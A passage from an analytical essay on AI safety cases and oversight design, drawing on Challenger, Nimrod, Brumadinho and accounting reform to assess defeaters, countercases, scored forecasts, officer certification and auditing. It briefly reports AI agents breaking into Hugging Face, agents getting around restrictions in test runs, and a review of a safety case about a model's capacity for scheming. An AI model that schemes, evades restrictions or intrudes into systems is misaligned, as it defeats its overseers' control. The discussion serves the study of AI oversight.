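Two papers published in 2026 argue that AI companies are repeating the mistakes behind earlier disasters. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply Vaughan's account of Challenger to AI, along with the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner. They identify four mechanisms:

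- Production pressure makes delay expensive and shifts the burden of proof onto people who urge caution.
- People treat the absence of an accident as evidence of safety.
- The division of labor keeps warnings from reaching those who could act on them, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy.
- Overseers lose their independence from the companies they oversee.

The comparison is closest on oversight. Boeing employees carried out much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to supervise, and AI developers define and run most of the evaluations meant to restrain them. The comparison is weaker as a prediction, because many large companies have commercial pressure, a good record and separate departments, and most never cause a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they accept that these cases cannot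 show how often the mechanisms end in failure. They also concede that "consistency is not proof", since the same signs would appear in a company that was learning.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on a wider range of accidents and argues that AI is not so different from other technology. One of its examples, Silicon Valley Bank, resembles Brumadinho. An internal test showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and its risk staff responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. Kroll and colleagues blame a culture that rejected bad news and rewarded short-term profit.

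Designers sometimes leave difficult decisions to operators, who then take the blame. After an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver, although the automated system had also failed. A designer who expects an operator to be punished has less to lose from an optimistic risk estimate. The conditions set for the Brumadinho dam worked similarly, because they moved responsibility to whoever broke them.

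Kroll and colleagues are persuasive about organizations but less so about measurement. To show that software companies can manage risk, they point to the "error budget", an agreed amount of failure beyond which engineers can hold back new features. A service that is allowed to be down 0.1% of the time has about 43 minutes of permitted downtime in a 30-day month, and everyone can see how many are left. A developer cannot track a budget for catastrophes this way. Kroll and colleagues also set aside risks from hypothetical future AI, which are a large part of what Anthropic tries to estimate in its reports.

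AI companies have near misses to study, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. NASA also had near misses and came to accept them. But NASA's involved the same joint each time, whereas AI developers often replace their best model within months, so a record without accidents comes mostly from older, weaker models. Running millions of copies of one model doesn't make up for this, because a flaw they share could affect all of them at once.

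AI developers also write their own thresholds. The auditor at Brumadinho allegedly departed from an accepted minimum of 1.3, and the pollution limit in Gujarat was law, so an outsider could see what the standard had been. Anthropic, by contrast, calls its policy voluntary and a "living document". *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced changes between twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks from seven developers. Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The developers' own accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. For example, Google DeepMind removed the figure "2x" from a threshold for faster AI research while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels.

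The 75% leaves out 173 new commitments, so the frameworks added commitments as well as weakening others. If all the new commitments count as strengthenings, weakenings make up about 48% of the total. Zhu used Claude models for the first round of coding and for the reliability checks, and no other person coded the changes independently. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened some commitments without clear justification.

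Zhu thinks structural secrecy could explain why accounts of the changes were vague, but not why they were vaguer about weakenings. Companies that want to look careful would produce that pattern, but so would staff who were keener to write about new safeguards, and Zhu infers no motive. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* defends some loosening because honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep, though GovAI worries that competitors will use Anthropic's revision as an excuse.

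California's fines for breaking a framework could also lead developers to promise less, but Zhu's figures show no sign of this so far. The share of weakenings was 78% in revisions before the law took effect in January 2026 and 72% afterwards, though twelve revisions are too few to rule out this effect. Barkett and colleagues suggest a better test of motive, checking whether revisions follow new safety findings or competitors' moves. Zhu recorded the direction of each change but did not compare its timing with either.

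## Safety-case and attestation designs tested against the cases

In the earlier cases, money, habit and honest error explained more of the low estimates than fear of blame did, so a design that only changes who gets punished would leave much of the distortion in place. Engineers and regulators have also proposed changing how people write a safety case, who checks it and what a signature means, but few of these ideas have been tested in controlled studies.

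### Recorded defeaters

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) requires the writer of a safety case to search for defeaters. The writer arranges the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims beneath it and evidence at the bottom. The narrower claims should guarantee the one above them, not merely suggest it. A writer who argues that a system is safe because the team has dealt with three hazards must also show that there are no others, or mark the gap.

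A defeater can undercut a claim by showing that the evidence for it is too weak, or rebut it with evidence that the claim is false. The author has to answer each defeater, change the system, or record the remaining doubt and consciously decide what to do about it. The case is complete when no remaining credible doubt would change the conclusion.

Bloomfield and Rushby also ask whether the evidence would look any different if the claim were false. One measure they recommend considering is

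weight of evidence = (T − F) / (T + F)

where T is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and F is the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Take the 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger. If the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as NASA's managers believed, T is almost 1. If it was 1 in 100, F is 0.79. The weight is about 0.12 on a scale that runs up to 1, so the flight record was nearly worthless as support for the managers' figure. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough ratings such as "low" and "high" to numbers here, but the question is the same.

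Recording a doubt does not make anyone deal with it. BAE's reports on the Nimrod listed 40% of the hazards as open, and the project team accepted the reports anyway. A list of defeaters would have helped only if an open entry automatically blocked sign-off. Even then, the assessors could have closed the entry on the hot-air duct by calling a fire "improbable", as they eventually did.

Authors can also game the list. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one way to express confidence, which is to count the defeaters the team has resolved. A team that has resolved 5 of 10 serious doubts could add 40 trivial ones, resolve them all and report 45 out of 50. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn about gaming in *Defeater Cards* and propose a standard card for each defeater. The card records who raised the doubt, how serious it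 is, why the team dismissed it, if it did, and what would reopen it. They based the card on 46 papers and applied it to two systems, but have not yet tested it with users.

Fear of lawsuits gives authors another reason to keep the list short. A legal safe harbor could ease this fear, but it could also weaken the developer's reason to remove the danger.

Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases and found that defeaters were among the most common ways of gaining confidence in a case, along with peer review and checklists. They recruited through their own professional networks, so the sample may lean toward people who like such methods. However, the literature search for *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) covered twenty years of papers and often found partial safety cases that mentioned no defeaters. Neither source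 shows whether recording defeaters makes a risk estimate more accurate.

The method does show how confident one must be in each part of an argument to be confident in its conclusion. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied it to a fragment of an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. To be 95% confident in a fragment with seven independent parts, they needed 99.3% confidence in each part. With 90% confidence in each, confidence in the fragment would be only 48% (0.9⁷), and a full safety case has many more parts.

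### A team that argues the system is dangerous

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a separate team write a countercase, which argues that the main claim is false. The second team has the easier task, since one strong defeater is enough.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a group led by the safety engineer Stephen Barrett reports trying this on a published safety case from Google DeepMind. DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) to cause such harm, and used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked these abilities.

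Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months and wrote three countercases. Their best objection was to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike got past ordinary controls and crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had hidden anything. The objection is strong because better stealth tests would not have answered it. The reviewers also thought the test results gave only weak support to the claim that the model lacked these abilities in actual use.

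The exercise shows that outsiders can find serious gaps in a few person-months, but not how reliably they do so. The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe, and a team with that aim will find something wrong with a sound case too. By the measure in Assurance 2.0, a long list of objections therefore has little weight until someone judges each one on its merits. A fairer test would be to plant known errors in several safety cases and count how many each kind of reviewer catches.

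The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether it had used the safety case to decide on a release, so some of the gaps may exist only in the published version. An embedded assessor could fill those gaps by asking for the missing documents. But an opposing team that the developer pays and can replace would face the same pressure as the auditors at Brumadinho.

### Starting from hazards

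The engineer Nancy Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main criticism is that they encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases themselves, call this criticism credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, cites research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias may be impossible to write.

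Leveson (2011) also claimed in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that some industries using safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, reviewing the paper, called this a "bold statement". A higher accident rate is weak evidence against safety cases, since offshore drilling is dangerous under any system of regulation, and several industries adopted safety cases because they had already had terrible accidents.

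In *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, Hawkins (2025) responds with a method that starts from what could go wrong. Someone writing a safety case for an insulin pump, for example, would first list the hazards: too much insulin, too little, and infection. The writer would then argue that the makers have controlled each hazard, stopping after every level of the argument to look for challenges and deal with them. An independent review follows, and the team updates the case for as long as the pump is in use.

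Hawkins separates the argument about hazards from the reasons for trusting the evidence, such as the competence of the staff who produced it. Safety cases often mix the two and include material "just in case", which makes a missing control harder to spot. Separating them would have made the Nimrod documents easier to read.

BAE's list of hazards included the duct, but the list was not enough to save the aircraft. The pause for challenges might have helped more if someone had used it to ask why a fire was judged improbable. A list would not have prevented the alleged change of minimum at Brumadinho either, because the engineers there already knew about liquefaction. Hawkins illustrates the method with the pump but does not compare teams that use it with teams that do not.

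### The dispute over AI safety cases

Much of the work on AI safety cases follows *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), which describes four ways to argue that a model will not cause a catastrophe: it is unable to, the developer's controls would stop it, it is trustworthy, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first argument has been the most common, and the evidence for it comes mainly from tests on a finished model.

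Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this is a safety case in name only. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful choices throughout its development, not because test planes didn't crash. In their view, a developer should start from hazards, show how it reduced each one during training as well as at release, and keep the case up to date until it retires the model. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, similarly argue that a case must cover the whole system and the people around it, because a model's danger depends on where it is used.

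The earlier cases give the critics some support. The Nimrod's safety case came more than thirty years after the manufacturer fitted the duct, when changing the design would have been expensive. A safety case that starts early also leaves a dated record of each threshold, so outsiders can see if anyone changes one. Barrett's reviewers, who used Assurance 2.0, likewise concluded that tests of the finished model were not enough without evidence about the developer's processes and organization.

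However, aircraft engineers can usually explain how a design choice prevents a failure, and AI developers often cannot. Feakins and colleagues list a sequence of training methods and safeguards that a developer might use to reduce the risk of a model helping to make weapons, and they admit that each is imperfect. They also cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming in tests from over 10% to under 1%. This improvement still leaves a developer far from showing that the chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million.

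They are less convincing when they dismiss "risk cases", which Clymer and colleagues had suggested reviewing alongside safety cases, on the grounds that Britain's defence ministry rejected them. The ministry rejected the name but, according to the MAA External Audit Panel, agreed to write requirements for what Haddon-Cave had called risk cases. Haddon-Cave also meant his risk cases to replace safety cases, whereas those suggested by Clymer and colleagues argue the opposite side and are closer to countercases.

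Feakins and colleagues discuss a more basic objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases would have bad "epistemic effects" on researchers and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case does collect evidence about risk, throughout development. But in the negotiation experiment, agents came to believe their own clients' valuations, which suggests that Greenblatt is right to worry about the effect on whoever writes the case, even one that starts from hazards. The remedy may be to have someone other than the writer estimate the risk.

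### Separating the estimate from the decision

Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes the safety case, a third party reviews it and a board or regulator decides. In theory, the developer and the reviewer can report a high risk without having to cancel anything. At Thiokol, by contrast, Robert Lund was both the vice president of engineering and one of the four managers who decided, so his colleague could ask him to think as a manager instead of an engineer.

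Having different people estimate risk and decide what to do about it is not enough by itself. In Gujarat, the auditors took the readings and the regulator decided how to respond, but the auditors depended on the factories for their income. The separation has to cover money and careers too, so that nobody who wants a launch can hire, promote or dismiss the person who estimates its risk.

It also helps if the estimator does not know the threshold. An engineer who knows the limit is 5% can report 4.9%, but one who knows only that it lies between 1% and 20% has no obvious number to aim for. Hiding the threshold is practical for an internal decision but impossible when the limit is in a law or a published framework. No study in the earlier cases tested separation on its own.

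### Scored forecasts

Another approach is to pay people for accuracy. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and reports q, the expected Brier penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right is unavoidable, because the event is uncertain. The second is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. A forecaster who cares only about the score therefore does best by reporting honestly.

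The incentive to report honestly is very weak when the misstatement is small. Suppose the forecaster believes the risk is 8% and the project can go ahead only if the stated risk is 5% or less. Reporting 5% adds (0.05 − 0.08)² = 0.0009 to the expected penalty. If the company deducts $10,000 from a bonus for each point of penalty, the false report costs the forecaster $9 on average. Any reward worth more than $9 for getting the project approved will outweigh that loss.

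More generally, if passing is worth B on the same scale, the best report is the threshold whenever the true belief is less than √B above it. A reward of 0.01, or $100 in this example, is enough to make everyone who believes the risk is between 5% and 15% report exactly 5%. The score would prevent the largest understatements but produce the same kind of bunching as in Gujarat.

Raising the stakes is impractical, because the company would have to deduct more than $11 million per point to outweigh a $10,000 reward for passing. It could instead replace the pass mark with a charge proportional to the stated risk, such as a larger safety budget. If the charge is k × q, where q is the stated risk, a forecaster who believes the risk is p does best by reporting p − k/2, as long as p is larger than k/2. The report is still too low, but always by k/2, so a reader who knows k can add that amount back.

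In a ten-month forecasting experiment by Chang and colleagues, people held accountable for outcomes made the most accurate forecasts. This is good evidence that scoring forecasts can improve honest judgment. But the participants had no launch to approve, so the experiment does not show that scoring still works when people are rewarded for a particular answer.

The score barely penalizes even an enormous lie about the risk of a catastrophe. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in a million adds about one millionth of a point to their expected penalty.

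### Rare failures and frequent warnings

Testing has the same limit as waiting for accidents. After 300 independent trials without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1% (0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%). That bound is useful for a delivery robot but not for a system whose failure would be catastrophic.

Even the 1% limit depends on the tests being independent. If the 300 tests are really 30 problems with ten slightly different wordings each, and the model does the same thing on all ten, the limit rises to about 10%. The graders may also miss failures. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a report that a system "passed N tests", which could also be true of an unreliable system if nobody counted the failures in between. A cautious analyst adds such doubts together, so a 5% statistical doubt and a 5% doubt about the grading leave at least 90%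 confidence.

Forecasters can still build a record on warning events that happen often. O-ring damage had appeared on seven of the 24 shuttle flights before Challenger. An engineer who had put the chance of damage at 5% per flight would have expected about one case and quickly learned that the estimate was wrong. For AI, a forecaster could predict how often agents will get around a restriction in the next 1,000 test runs. If a forecast of 5% was accurate, there would be about 50 cases, give or take seven. If the true rate was 8%, there would be about 80, too many to put down to bad luck.

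A good record on warnings does not fully carry over to catastrophes. The chance of a disaster that begins with a warning event is

P(warning event) × P(disaster if the warning event happens)

and forecasters get feedback only on the first part. NASA's booster team could have become excellent at predicting erosion while still believing that erosion was harmless. Some disasters also give little warning. At Brumadinho, the expert panel found no apparent signs of distress before the dam failed.

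The person who counts the warnings should not be the one whose forecast depends on them. A team that expected a high count to embarrass it could lower the count by searching fewer test runs.

### Personal certification by officers

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is the best-known modern experiment with personal signatures. Section 302 requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify, for each annual and quarterly report, that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's controls and told the auditors about serious weaknesses. Section 906 adds a criminal penalty of up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false report.

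Under this design, the person at the top can't use "nobody told me" as a defense. The officials with final authority over Challenger's launch did not know about Thiokol's objections. A duty to certify that they had asked for objections might have changed that, but only if the people below them had answered.

Evidence from accounting is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies manipulated their accounting estimates less after the act passed, but did more to shift profits by changing actual business decisions, such as cutting research spending. Certification may have contributed to both changes, but so may the many other reforms Congress introduced at the same time and alarm over the scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings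 Numbers Value-Relevant?*, studied an earlier order that required executives of large companies to swear to their accounts by August 2002. Investors hardly reacted to whether executives had certified, perhaps because they already knew which companies to distrust.

Convictions are also hard to get. Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in its accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005. A rule that punishes officers only for certifying what they know is false is fair to honest officers, but it also gives dishonest officers a reason to avoid checking whether their reports are accurate.

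Investigators can later check a company's accounts against what it really earned, but no audit can establish whether a catastrophic risk was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. It therefore makes more sense for an officer to certify facts that somebody can check: that they read the list of open defeaters, that the report includes the highest estimate any of the company's experts gave, and that it names every firm that refused to sign.

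Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose a more demanding design in which the person who decides on a release writes a "Personal Understanding Statement". In it, the person would claim to understand the decision, how it has been framed, the system in its setting and the argument that the system is safe. They would also list what they do not understand. Assessors would test whether the person can explain these things, reason about them, make predictions, challenge them and revise them. Barrett and colleagues devised such tests for a fictional robotics company but have not yet tried them on a decision-maker.

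The officers who approved the Nimrod's safety case would probably have failed the design's test, which counts in its favor. The design would have helped less at Thiokol, where the managers knew the joint well and still overruled their engineers. A signer who fears a lawsuit may also leave gaps off the list.

Barrett's review of the DeepMind case recommended almost the opposite arrangement, a no-blame culture in which the organization is the author of the safety case. The two arrangements can be compatible if the organization is responsible for the risk estimate and the individual is responsible only for having read the safety case, asked questions and disclosed what they knew.

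### Assigned auditors and published dissent

Randomly assigned auditors, central payment and back-checks have the strongest evidence of any design here, since together they removed about 80% of the false compliance in Gujarat's pollution reports. An AI regulator could copy much of this by assigning an evaluator at random, paying them from a fund to which all developers contribute, and having a second team repeat a fifth of the tests on a stored copy of the model. If cheating on a test gains an evaluator G and the second team always detects cheating on the tests it repeats, the fine must exceed 5G to make cheating unprofitable.

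Back-checks work on measurements. A second team can check whether a model scored 0.613 on a test, but it can only form its own opinion on whether a "very low" rating for the risk of catastrophe is right. Random assignment also needs a large pool of qualified evaluators, which the AI field does not have yet.

For matters of judgment, the nearest equivalent is to publish disagreement. A report would include each expert's estimate, written before any discussion, and the reasons of anyone who refused to sign. This would have revealed that two firms, according to the BBC, would not approve the Brumadinho dam. NASA's staff would also have learned that Thiokol's engineers still objected after the private discussion. Asking aloud whether anyone disagrees is a poor substitute, since nobody spoke up when asked on the evening before the launch.

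US financial regulation already has a version of this rule. When a listed company changes its auditor, it must announce the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements. The former auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. Illinois could close a gap in its AI law by requiring the same when developers change auditors.

If objecting carries no penalty, a nervous expert can also avoid blame by objecting to everything, much as Rockwell could defend its ambiguous statement about the ice whatever happened. Asking dissenters for numerical estimates, and recording how accurate those estimates are for frequent events, would make empty objections easier to recognize. METR's decision to publish both versions of its review of Anthropic is promising, but it is a single example, and no study has measured whether publishing dissent improves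 estimates.

### Protected reporting

An engineer who sees a problem may need to bypass a manager who would rather not hear about it. After the Nimrod accident, the defence ministry gave engineers in airworthiness posts a direct line to the new regulator. The MAA External Audit Panel found that they could use it if necessary, but this does not show that anyone had. The panel also found that the regulator's staff were too busy with other priorities to make full use of the safety reports they were already receiving.

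Since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots, mechanics and others in US civil aviation, partly because they were reluctant to admit mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, but the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. This encourages people to disclose near misses early, while reckless conduct can still be punished.

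In business, protecting employees from retaliation may not be enough to get them to report wrongdoing. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where the law often gives whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, and 14% elsewhere. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, so the payments may not explain the whole gap. Most of the employees whose names became public said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities.

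Protected reporting can reveal what somebody already knows, such as TÜV SÜD employees' doubts about the dam. It does nothing about a danger that the whole team has come to accept. It can also fail to cover reports to the people an engineer would most naturally talk to, such as the outside auditors whom the Illinois law leaves out.

### The designs compared

The table shows the best available evidence that each design reduces each kind of distortion. "Observational" covers single examples and comparisons without random assignment, and a dash means the design does not directly address that distortion. The experimental evidence comes from political forecasts and pollution audits, not safety cases.

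| Design | Missing evidence | Understated risk | Moved threshold | Narrow scope | Vague wording | Ignored conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded defeaters | Untested | Untested | – | Untested | – | Untested |
| Team arguing that the system is dangerous | Observational | Untested | – | Observational | – | – |
| Starting from hazards | Untested | – | – | Untested | – | Untested |
| Separating the estimate from the decision | – | Untested | Untested | – | – | – |
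| Scored forecasts of frequent events | – | Experimental | – | – | Untested | – |
| Officer certification | Untested | Observational | – | – | – | Untested |
| Assigned auditors with back-checks | Experimental | Experimental | – | – | – | – |
| Published dissent | Untested | Untested | Untested | – | – | – |
| Protected reporting | Observational | – | – | – | – | Untested |
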